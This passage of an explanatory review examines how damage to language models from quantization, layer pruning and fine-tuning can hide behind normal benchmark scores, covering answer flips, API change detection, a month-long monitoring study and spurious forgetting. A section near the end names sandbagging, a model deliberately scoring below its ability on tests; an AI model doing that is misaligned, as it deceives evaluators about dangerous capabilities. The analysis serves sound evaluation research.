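| Questions | 3% flips | 9% flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
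| 25,000 | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |

Halving the smallest detectable loss takes four times as many questions. A loss of a given size is harder to detect when there are more flips, because the extra flips in both directions add noise.

Questions that never flip add to the cost of testing without helping to measure the loss. Kübler and colleagues looked for them in a benchmark of 12,032 questions by running the original model ten times with a little randomness. For 5,604 of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. Dropping these would have nearly halved the cost of testing and kept 86% of the flips in a 4-bit version of the model and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache. The saving depends on damage behaving like noise and mostly affecting questions the model was already unsure about. A change that wiped out one well-mastered skill would mostly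 affect the questions they propose to drop.

Pooling questions from several benchmarks can dilute a loss confined to one of them. Kübler and colleagues therefore also check whether the largest drop on any single benchmark is bigger than chance would produce, much as ASHA's criteria let a large loss at one frequency count by itself. A copy of Llama-3.1 8B with 8-bit weights passed the pooled test, with an overall drop of only 0.11 points. But its largest drop on a single benchmark was of a size that chance would produce only 1.4% of the time. That could be a real loss in one kind of task, but the evidence is weak because the team ran three tests on each of more than a dozen copies.

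Even an obvious drop in score may come from how a model is served rather than from its weights. A 4-bit version of a larger Llama model scored 17.7%, against 57.2% for the original. When the team spot-checked the 4-bit version on different serving software, the drop was much smaller, which suggests that a serving fault caused most of it.

### Do flips show damage?

Answers can flip even when nobody has changed the model. Models pick each token, or piece of text, with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, so two runs should match exactly. In practice they may not, because computers round off each sum, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware, the software, and which other users' requests the computer is handling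 at the same time.

Kübler and colleagues measured the effect with four set-ups that should have given the same answers as the original. Repeating the run flipped 1.31% of the answers, or about 330 questions. Using one processor instead of eight flipped 2.40%, an older type of processor 2.73%, and different serving software 2.76%. None of the four showed a significant loss overall, but scores on a single benchmark moved by as much as half a point. The problem is worse for models that write out long chains of reasoning, whose accuracy can vary by up to 9% between set-ups that should be equivalent, according to an earlier finding the team cites.

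This noise matters in a dispute over how to interpret flips. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, after testing several ways of shrinking models. Quantization usually changed accuracy by less than 2 points but flipped up to 13.6% of answers. They argued that developers who looked only at accuracy were missing large changes in behaviour.

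On a question with four options, a changed right answer must become wrong, while a changed wrong answer has only about a one-in-three chance of becoming right. Many answers can still change with little effect on the score, because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers and a small disturbance therefore changes a larger share of them. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For the largest Llama 2 model, it averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version of that model changed 5.0% of the original's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

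At those rates, a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right would lose 30 of its right answers and change 53 of its wrong ones. If 40% of those 53 change to the right option, the model gains 21 right answers. Its score falls by only 0.9 percentage points, although 51 answers have switched between right and wrong.

To find out whether flips mean worse answers, Dutta and colleagues gave the models 80 two-part writing and reasoning tasks and had GPT-4 mark the results out of ten. The largest Llama 2 model scored 7.43, and its six quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The team also read the answers and found that the 4-bit version they examined often ignored instructions and rambled. This is some evidence of damage that multiple-choice scores did not show, but the marks are noisy. The 8-bit version that scored 7.23 had hardly any flips, and some quantized versions of a smaller model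 scored higher than the unquantized model. The team describes flips as only a warning that behaviour has changed.

Kübler and colleagues object that a fixed limit on flips gives the wrong answer in both directions. They tested a limit of 5%, based on a remark in the earlier paper, alongside their own test:

| Copy | Flips | Change in score | Probability of a drop this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
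| Llama 8B, same set-up run again | 1.31% | +0.02 points | 63% |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights and calculations | 8.71% | +0.04 points | 60% |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 9.03% | −0.79 points | 0.002% |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and calculations | 4.18% | −0.61 points | 0.001% |

The second and third copies have almost the same flip rate, but only the third has a measurable loss. The fourth has lost ability even though its flip rate is below the limit.

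Later work suggests that the flip rate mostly measures how far a model's probabilities have moved, regardless of direction. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares the flip rate with total variation, the share of probability that has shifted from some tokens to others. The two are nearly equal in compressed models, and adding random noise to the original model's outputs reproduces their ratio to within 4%.

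Similarly, in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), 8-bit versions of image-recognition models kept their accuracy but changed 2.4 to 4.1% of their decisions. Two conversions of the same model that used different sample images to set the rounding disagreed about as often, so some flips depend on an arbitrary choice of sample. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a sensible correction, which is to count only the flips in excess of those that restarts and changes of software or batch produce anyway.

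Kübler's team seems right that flips alone are not evidence of damage, since a copy can change many answers without getting worse. But their test detects a loss only on the questions it includes. A copy with 9% flips and an unchanged multiple-choice score could still be worse at writing a long report, and a high flip rate is a good reason to test for that.

### Detecting changes from outside

Customers who use a model over the internet usually cannot run the reference copy, and they may not know the company has changed the model. Repeating a full benchmark every day is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect a change.

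Some companies return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of those probabilities. They repeat this several times, average the results to reduce noise, and compare the averages with earlier ones. To judge whether a difference is real, they pool the old and new results, split them at random many times, and count how often the two groups differ by at least as much.

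To test the method, the team made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, or pruning that removed about one weight in a thousand. A test of 100 algebra questions reliably detected pruning only once about one weight in sixteen was gone. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring with the method would cost 14 cents a year per model, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. The main drawback is that only 23% of the services the team could reach on a large marketplace for models returned the probabilities the method needs.

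When a service returns only text, a customer can test the model with border inputs, which are prompts where its two most likely next tokens are nearly tied. These near-ties are an extreme case of the narrow margins that made answers flip for Dutta's team. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows why these prompts are so sensitive to changes in the model.

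A model gives every possible next token a score. If only two tokens matter and g is the first one's lead over the second, the chance that the model picks the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose that a small change to the model raises g by 0.1. The effect on P depends on the temperature and on whether the tokens were tied:

| Temperature | Tied at first (g = 0) | Clear favourite (g = 1) |
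|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 52.5% | 73.1% → 75.0% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 73.1% | 99.995% → 99.998% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At a low temperature, a tiny change in g, the logit gap between two tokens, turns an even split into a near certainty but has no visible effect when one token is already a clear favourite. The information that one answer gives about g is P(1 − P)/T², where P is the probability of one of the tokens and T is the temperature. Item response theory uses the same kind of quantity to identify the most useful test items. For tied tokens, the information equals 1/(4T²), which grows without limit as T approaches zero. For any other pair, it approaches zero because P(1 − P) shrinks much faster than T².

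Chauvin and colleagues prove this for any number of tokens. They measure sensitivity as a signal-to-noise ratio, which is how far a small change in the weights moves the probabilities, relative to the randomness of the answers. As the temperature falls to zero, the ratio goes to infinity if two or more tokens tie for the highest score and to zero if one token leads. The only exception is a change that shifts all the tied scores equally, which is very unlikely.

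Rounding makes exact ties fairly common, though they should otherwise be extremely rare. The team finds them by sending very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeping any that produce different answers. With up to 2,000 prompts, they found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial services. They then record 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later check whether three new answers to each come from the same mix.

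A common measure of such detectors is the chance that an altered model gets a higher alarm score than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In trials on nine open-weight models, border inputs reached 0.9 on this measure, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88.

Both methods have found changes in commercial services. In the earlier study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, whose weights customers might expect to stay the same. None of the companies the team asked confirmed what had happened. In the later study, the team used border inputs and found eight lasting changes among 53 services in 23 days.

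Neither method can tell whether a change is a loss. Removing one weight in a thousand may have no effect on any ability, and new software can alter the probabilities without altering the weights. One of the eight changes matched an announcement by Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer model with 14 billion. Customers had good reason to want to know, but the new model may well have given better answers. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) tests for changes in a model's writing style, such as its vocabulary and emotional tone, and its method has the same limitation.

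These tests are best used as a cheap first check, followed by a proper test of ability if they detect a change. A customer who waits until then to start testing ability has no baseline, so the customer has to record the old model's answers to real test questions while that model is still available. Doctors monitoring patients on cisplatin similarly have to measure hearing before the first dose or very soon after it.

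### Thirty days of Claude Opus 5.5

Users often complain that a new model has got worse within weeks of its launch, and they are sometimes right. Chauvin and colleagues mention that faults in Anthropic's systems worsened Claude's answers for weeks in 2025. In September 2026 the blogger Nathan Langley, who writes as NinjaHawk, started the LiveNerf project to look for such a decline in Claude Opus 5.5. The results are in NinjaHawk (2026), *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*.

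NinjaHawk first looked for questions hard enough to be useful, putting 2,336 questions in science, mathematics and other subjects to the model four times each. The model got about 93% right at the first attempt. It was always right or always wrong on about 97% of the questions, which left 78 that it sometimes got right. Every day from 24 September, LiveNerf ran those 78 questions and 12 control questions with the same prompts, marking and software version.

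| Period | Right answers | Median length of output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 (baseline) | 58.4% | 588 |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | 606 |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | 594 |

Neither later period differed from the baseline by more than its standard error of 1.8 points, so LiveNerf detected no decline. The smallest change it could reliably detect was about 6.6 points per ten-day period. Halving that threshold would take roughly four times as many answers.

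A drop of 6.6 points is only about five of the panel's 78 questions. If the model did as well as before on all other questions, its score on the full set of 2,336 would fall by just 0.2 points. LiveNerf is therefore quite sensitive to a slight general weakening, which should show up first in questions at the edge of the model's ability.

NinjaHawk also checked whether the panel could detect known changes. The test normally runs with Claude's reasoning effort set to "high". Lowering it to medium cut accuracy by 4.2 points (standard error 3.9), and lowering it to low cut accuracy by 8.3 points (standard error 4.5). Neither drop would count as a clear loss by the project's 99% standard. Output length fell much more clearly, by 26% at medium and 62% at low. Since the median length hardly moved during the 30 days, a large hidden cut in effort seems unlikely.

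The panel failed a harder test, in which NinjaHawk swapped in an older model, Claude Opus 5. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points, but the standard error was 6.3, so NinjaHawk could not distinguish the two models by their scores. The older model's output was about 23% shorter, which might have revealed the swap. The daily results combine more answers than this trial did, but NinjaHawk has not shown that they are enough to detect such a swap.

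A review of 80 questions, including two that NinjaHawk later excluded, found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. Selecting questions with inconsistent results probably increased the number of faulty ones, because a badly written question can produce inconsistent answers however able the model is. A wrong key can also hide a loss, since a model that stops giving the true answer may start to match the key. NinjaHawk published these faults but kept the panel unchanged, because replacing questions halfway through would have made later scores hard to compare with the baseline.

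The baseline began about two and a half days after the launch, so LiveNerf could not have detected a decline before then. LiveNerf also does not directly test long conversations or programming work in which the model acts as an agent. The panel leaves out every question that Opus 5.5 always got right in screening, so the daily score might not change if the model lost a skill it had fully mastered.

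## Which damage leaves a model's test scores normal?

A model's test score falls only if the damage affects its answers to the questions in that test. To find out which kinds of damage standard scores miss, researchers damage a copy of a model in a known way, much as hearing researchers did with the chinchillas, then compare its standard scores with its results on harder or broader tests. Most of the models studied are open-weight and have at most about 70 billion weights. They are probably far smaller than the leading commercial models, so the exact figures may not apply to those.

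### Removing whole layers

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each adjusting the output of the one before. A model with around 8 billion weights has about 30 layers. Some layers change their input very little, so developers who want a faster model often try removing them.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues removed layers from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025). The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only gradually. Its accuracy on AIME, a set of 30 competition problems that take thousands of tokens of reasoning, was near zero once a tenth of the layers were removed. The paper's results for removing a single layer are inconsistent. AIME accuracy collapsed in one comparison, but in another the model still did better when it had more tokens to reason with. With two or three layers removed, extra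 tokens hardly helped.

The damaged copies often got stuck repeating the same text. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token passage appeared in it at least ten times. With one pruning method, removing one layer raised the share of looping answers from 10% to 40%, and removing two raised it to 100%. Fine-tuning then removed nearly all the loops but did not restore accuracy.

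Long reasoning may be fragile partly because errors compound. If a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and damage lowers this to 99%, the loss would be hard to notice on one-step questions. But on a problem that requires 100 correct steps, the success rate would fall from 61% to 37%.

But pruning also damages tasks with only one step. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from three models and gave them sums with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29%. Fine-tuning the pruned copies on the original models' answers raised it only to 51.1%. After the same kind of fine-tuning, a pruned Llama model kept about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out mathematics, code or summaries.

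The missing ability also showed up in the models' mistakes. Shrestha and colleagues had another AI model classify the errors in 200 wrong answers to school mathematics problems, 100 from an intact Qwen model and 100 from its pruned and repaired copy. Faulty logic accounted for 67 of the intact model's wrong answers and 66 of the copy's, but answers with sound reasoning and an arithmetic slip rose from 14 to 23.

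The ear has redundancy because thousands of inner hair cells do much the same job, but a model's layers are not interchangeable in this way. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing certain single layers from Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy on school mathematics by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Shrestha and colleagues found that other layers could be removed with little effect, and that the critical layers were in different places in different models. A stable multiple-choice score may therefore mean that the model has spare capacity, or only that the test doesn't use the missing layers. The mathematics results suggest the second explanation.

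### Choosing an answer or writing one

Multiple-choice scoring also makes tests easier. Usually, the model doesn't write an answer, and a program selects the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The right option only has to be more probable than three others. When the model writes freely, the right token has to be more probable than every other token in its vocabulary, which has about 150,000 tokens for Qwen3. An audiologist would make a speech test easier in the same way by showing the patient four words and then playing one of them.

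In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights from Qwen3-8B and tested it on 200 questions in each of nine languages, both as multiple choice and with written answers. Among the questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped from first to third or fourth in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

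For example, when asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned copy answered "the 15th century". The second answer is vaguer but true, and the marking program counted it as a failure because it lacked the expected words. Some of the apparent loss may therefore be a change in wording. However, Wen and colleagues report that two other marking methods gave results in the same direction, and a developer would want to know if a copy had become vaguer.

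The gap between multiple-choice and written performance depends on the model. Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights kept nearly all of their multiple-choice accuracy while their written answers got worse. In smaller Qwen models, pruning damaged both formats about equally, or damaged multiple choice more. But Phi-3-mini, which is also small, had a large gap, so size alone doesn't explain the difference between models.

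### When other parts make up for the damage

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported that when one layer of a language model was switched off, a later layer often compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same in several families of models after switching off single attention heads, the units within a layer that carry information from one part of the text to another. This self-repair was incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt, though it sometimes more than made up for the head's original effect.

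Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out how much damage self-repair hides. Their test sentences mention two people, for example Mary and John at a store, and end just after John gives a drink to someone. The model should continue with "Mary". The researchers measured the lead of the right name over the wrong one in the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. They then switched off the heads that retrieve the right name and compared the support those heads had been adding with the actual fall in the lead:

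repair = support removed − fall in the lead

To confirm that other heads were responsible, they repeated the test with the responding heads frozen at the output they had given before the damage. These are the results for the smallest and largest models:

| Model | Support removed | Fall in the lead | Fall with the responding heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 0.80 | −0.07 (a slight rise) | 0.73 |
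| Pythia, 12 billion weights | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The small model's output showed no sign of damage. Much of its repair came from heads that normally suppress the leading name and that suppressed it less when it lost support. In the intact small model, this suppression equalled about a quarter of the final lead, compared with a twentieth in the large model, so the large model had less suppression to remove.

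The same thing happened when Gupta and colleagues rounded the retrieving heads' weights to 4 bits instead of switching the heads off. About 55% of the lost support reached the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest, though the share didn't rise with every increase in model size.

This seems to conflict with the many studies in which larger models withstand compression better. But Gupta and colleagues compared models after roughly equal amounts of damage, and the same compression method may do less damage to a larger model. Their evidence also comes from a single narrow task. It is a good reason not to assume that a compression method harmless in a small model will be harmless in a large one, but it doesn't show that large models are generally more fragile.

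"Repair" may be the wrong word for all this. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing new switches on. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and varied the strength λ of the internal signal that carried most of the verdict. At λ = 1 the signal was normal, at 0 it was absent, and at −1 it favoured the opposite verdict. Between those limits, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

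contribution = b + γλ

Suppose that b is 0.5 and γ is −2. The component contributes −1.5 when the signal is intact, which counts against the verdict, and 0.5 when the signal is gone. The contribution rises by 2 because the component offsets the signal in proportion to the signal's strength, and losing the signal removes that offset. A researcher who compared only these two states might think the component had started compensating for the lost signal.

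Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. This is strong evidence against a hidden reserve that activates when needed, at least for these components. The heads that Gupta and colleagues found to suppress the leading name also fit this account.

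Self-repair is rather unlike the compensation in a chinchilla's brain, which takes days to weeks to develop. When a researcher switches off a head, other heads respond within the same calculation, and the model's weights don't change. Off-frequency listening is a closer match, because the hair cells beside a dead region respond to the vibration that reaches them as they always would, without becoming more sensitive. Freezing the responding heads works much like the masking noise in the TEN test, because both stop a substitute from hiding the damage.

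The substitutes are hard to find in an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. When the researchers removed heads one at a time, a backup head looked more important than a randomly chosen head only 60% of the time, little better than chance. After they removed the three main heads for the task, the figure was 94%. A developer who decides what to prune by testing heads one at a time could easily delete the backups without noticing, and the next round of pruning might then do far more harm than expected.

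### Reasoning for longer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a damaged model might also keep its score by reasoning for longer.

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tested quantized copies of several such models on mathematics, science, coding and logic. These are some of the results for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights:

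| Copy | Average score | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.8% | – |
| 4-bit, adjusted to offset rounding errors (GPTQ) | 74.6% | +4% |
| 4-bit, plain rounding | 75.6% | +43% |
| 3-bit (HQQ) | 64.4% | +60% |

The copy with plain rounding scored as well as the original but wrote 43% more text. This extra output can cancel the savings from quantization. A smaller Qwen model took 285 seconds to finish one benchmark at full precision and 292 seconds at 4 bits, even though the 4-bit software can produce each token faster.

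Pruning can have a similar effect. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that one pruned model's reasoning on school mathematics grew from 386 to 799 tokens, while its accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. On AIME problems, its accuracy fell by 14 points even though its reasoning grew by a quarter. Researchers who mark only the final answer miss changes in the reasoning. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own tests, since a pruned model might reach the right answer through degraded reasoning.

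In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) give good reasons to doubt that the extra reasoning makes up for weaker steps. They quantized a model with 1.5 billion weights to 3 bits and gave it 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, while the average length of its reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, the quantized model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The unquantized model did this in 19 of its 72 wrong answers.

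Lotfi and colleagues then made the models less likely to write 50 tokens that signal hesitation, such as "wait" and "alternatively". Across five models, this shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23% on average and mostly preserved or improved accuracy. If all the extra reasoning had been useful, accuracy should have dropped.

Lian and colleagues got a different result when they asked quantized models to be brief. All three of their prompts shortened the 3-bit model's reasoning on a coding test, but accuracy fell by 5 to 11 points. They didn't give the same prompts to the full-precision model, which might have lost just as much. A fair test would give both copies the same token limit. Wang and colleagues did that with their layer-pruned models, and the damaged copies fell further behind as the limit rose. If the damaged copies had been compensating with longer reasoning, the gap would have shrunk.

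Mild quantization may not lengthen reasoning. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that its length hardly changed at common 4-bit and 8-bit settings and grew only at harsher ones. At the extreme, *STEPQuant* (2026) describes a model that used an average of 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, close to its limit of 65,536, and got almost none right.

There is little evidence that longer reasoning protects a damaged model's score, though it may in some mild cases. Reasoning length is still worth measuring, because a copy that needs 43% more tokens for the same score has changed in a way the score doesn't show. The audiogram has no equivalent, because testers record whether patients respond, not how hard they had to listen.

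### Languages and long documents

Clinics miss some hearing damage because they don't test above 8,000 Hz. Developers can similarly miss damage if they test a model mostly with short questions in English.

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, compared five models with their quantized copies. Across all tasks, 8-bit copies lost less than 1 point on average, and 4-bit copies lost between 1.8 and 6.9 points depending on the method. Losses on some tasks were much larger. When models had to find a fact hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the worst 4-bit method lowered scores by an average of 23 points.

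That method, BNB-nf4, also did more harm in languages other than English. On long texts, it lowered scores by at most 4.6 points in English, 14 in other widely used languages and 8.4 in languages with little text online, such as Swahili. But the effect depends heavily on the model. On this multilingual test, BNB-nf4 lowered Llama-3.1 70B's score by 59 points, while the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6.

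*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) tested a different method on Llama 3.3 70B and found no greater damage in other languages than in English. However, that study relied on automatic marking, which may have missed some of the damage. According to *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), automatic measures "severely underestimate damage from quantization". When people judged the models' answers to realistic prompts, they reported drops of 16.6% and 16.0%, far larger than the drops in the automatic scores. A developer can therefore test the right language and still miss the damage if the marking is automatic.

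An audiologist can widen a hearing test by adding frequencies until there are no large gaps, but widening a model's test is much harder because nobody has a complete list of a model's abilities. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) made a partial list with a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of labelled concepts. They then checked which concepts came up in ten common benchmarks. For a Llama model, 314 concepts were missing altogether, including some legal ones. How an assistant should behave when a user asks it to play a role was among the most thinly covered concepts. The method can't find a gap for a concept that the tool itself has missed.

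### Skills that fine-tuning leaves behind

Fine-tuning can improve the skills a developer measures while others decline. Shrestha and colleagues came across several cases while trying to repair pruned models. They removed the same quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1 8B and fine-tuned it in different ways. The figures below are percentages of the unpruned model's scores:

| Fine-tuning data | Multiple choice | School mathematics | Summaries |
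|---|---|---|---|
| A public set of questions and answers (Dolci) | 88% | 47% | 7% |
| The unpruned model's own answers to another set (Alpaca) | 91% | 72% | 86% |

One of the two copies has almost stopped producing acceptable summaries, even though their multiple-choice scores are so close that a developer might choose between them on cost. Both started from the same pruned model, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning. The low summarization score could reflect a change in how the copy writes rather than a lost ability to summarize.

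More fine-tuning data did not solve the problem. With about ten times as much data, a pruned Qwen model went from 33% to 54% of its original score in school mathematics. It also improved on one coding test but got worse on another and at summarizing, so its average across the four tasks rose only from 46.8% to 48.0%. A developer who tracked only mathematics would have overestimated the recovery.

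The results show that the choice of training data can decide which skills survive. They don't show how often fine-tuning an intact model destroys a skill that nobody measures, because these models had already lost a quarter of their layers. Doctors who give cisplatin know which pitches to watch, but developers usually don't know in advance which skills fine-tuning will harm.

### Do harder tests work like speech in noise?

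Background noise helps reveal hearing damage because it often affects damaged ears more than healthy ones. Similarly, a harder test helps reveal damage in a model only if it widens the score gap between the damaged copy and the reference copy.

More confusing answer options don't seem to widen the accuracy gap between the pruned and intact models. Wen and colleagues replaced the wrong options in their multiple-choice test with ones spelled more like the right answer. This made the test harder, and the intact model's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 85.0%. But pruning lowered accuracy by 3.2 points with the ordinary options and 2.9 with the confusing ones. The new options were confusing only in their spelling, and options closer in meaning might give a different result.

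Longer inputs reveal the damage better. In experiments by Mekala and colleagues, the 4-bit copies fell further behind the originals as the text got longer. A long-text test is probably the closest equivalent to a speech-in-noise hearing test, because the model has to pick out one fact from many irrelevant words. Mekala and colleagues suggest that small rounding errors in how a model tracks word positions may add up over a long text, which would be a weakness specific to quantization.

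A test can also be too hard to show a loss. Mekala and colleagues asked the models to judge pairs of claims about whole books, where random guessing gets 25% of the pairs right. The intact models got only about 30% right, so the quantized copies could drop only about five points before reaching chance.

Quantization had mixed effects on models' ability to meet several requirements at once. Mekala and colleagues asked models to write stories that met 9, 23 or 39 requirements, and GPT-4o checked how many each story satisfied. With two of the five quantization methods, the quantized copies fell further behind the originals as the number of requirements increased. One of these, an 8-bit method, had done well on nearly everything else. With the other three methods, the copies did about as well as the originals overall.

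As item response theory predicts, a test closer to the model's limit will show a bigger drop than an easy one, whatever makes the harder test hard. A wider gap therefore doesn't always mean that a test is especially good at finding damage. To rule out difficulty as the cause, a developer can compare tests on which the original model scores about the same.

The results of Lian and colleagues allow a comparison of this kind. They quantized a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights to 3 bits:

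| Test | Original | 3-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the likeliest ending to a short passage (HellaSwag) | 50% | 49% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 60% | 58% |
| Using software tools over several turns of conversation | 52% | 31% |

The original model scored between 50% and 60% on all three tests, so question difficulty can't explain why only the last score collapsed. Something about long tasks with many dependent steps exposes this damage, as it did in the layer-pruned models.

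The test's token limit may account for part of that drop. Lian and colleagues limited the models to 4,096 tokens of reasoning per step, and on most of their other tasks the 3-bit copy had reasoned for longer than the original. A copy that needs more tokens to reach the same answer would do worse under such a limit.

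## Is a failed test a lost ability, a blocked one or a withheld one?

Suppose an altered model answers 20% of a set of questions correctly, while its reference copy answers 80%, and the developer has ruled out a serving fault. The model may have lost the ability, meaning its weights no longer hold it. The ability may instead be blocked, meaning it is still in the weights but the usual questions don't elicit it. Or the model may be withholding the ability by deliberately scoring below it, which AI researchers call sandbagging.

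A patient can fail a hearing test because hair cells in the ear have died, because wax is blocking the ear, or because the patient is pretending not to hear. These correspond to a lost, a blocked and a withheld ability in a model. Doctors tell such causes apart by differential diagnosis, which means listing the possible causes of a symptom and looking for tests that come out differently for each. What a developer should do about a model's failed test also depends on the cause. A better prompt may be enough to fix a blocked ability, but the developer has to teach a lost one again. If the test was meant to check for dangerous abilities, a blocked or withheld ability is worse than a lost one, because the model can do more than its score suggests.

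### Another route to the same ability

A bone conduction test can distinguish a blocked middle ear from a damaged cochlea because the vibration reaches the cochlea by a route that bypasses the middle ear. For a model, the other route could be a differently worded question, an explicit instruction, a few worked examples in the prompt, or a short round of extra training.

Sometimes a single instruction can bring out an ability that a test seemed to show was missing. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) scored models on how well they held back from giving advice. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 5.91 by default and 9.32 when told to show restraint, while comparable models scored between 8.0 and 8.9 by default. The size of the gain depends on who marks the answers, and the most cautious estimate is about 1.5 points. One instruction could hardly have taught the model restraint, so the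 ability must have been there already. But restraint is closer to a habit than a skill, and the instruction also told the model what the markers were looking for. Telling a model to be good at chemistry would probably help less if it had started failing chemistry questions.

Facts can also be blocked for some forms of question and not others. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) gave models identical training on new facts, but how well each model could produce those facts depended on which forms of question it had practised beforehand.

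If a new prompt gets the right answers without giving them away, the model still has the ability. A failed prompt is much weaker evidence that the ability is lost, because another prompt might work. Researchers who want stronger evidence usually train the model a little and see how much of the ability returns.

### Forgetting that is mostly a loss of access

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used this approach with invented people in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, so they knew exactly which facts the model had learned and when. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. The researchers trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on questions and answers about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 other invented people.

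Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of this last stage, which lasted tens of thousands of steps. The team doubted that so little training could have erased so many facts. To check, they took copies of the model at various points, trained each copy for one pass on questions about half of the old people, and tested it on the other half. Since the facts were invented, learning one person's birthday would not help the model guess anyone else's.

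The copies taken during those first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100% on the people left out of the retraining, and those taken at the end recovered to 96%. Without retraining, the final model scored about 11%. So of the 89 points it appeared to have lost, about 85 were blocked and only about 4 were really gone. The retraining covered tens of thousands of people but contained none of the facts in the test.

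Zheng and colleagues explain the result by treating performance as the sum of knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of question. The new training quickly disrupted task alignment but left the knowledge almost intact. Keeping the model's lowest layers fixed during the last stage prevented some of the damage, raising final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

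Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) later offered a more detailed mechanism in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a model on two sets of invented facts, A and B, and then only on new facts whose answers resembled those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then declined slowly and permanently.

Their explanation starts from the fact that questions about different people look alike to the model. If α is the share of structure that all the questions have in common, then to a first approximation

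movement of each old fact = −α × (average error on the new facts)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so training shifts them all together. The shift favours the kind of answer that the new facts have. Here is an invented example, with the scores a model might give to possible answers to one question from set A:

| Stage | Right answer | Best rival in set A | Best answer of the new kind | Result |
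|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 5 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| After the shared shift | 5 | 3 | 6 | Wrong |
| After the shift reverses | 5 | 3 | 2 | Right |
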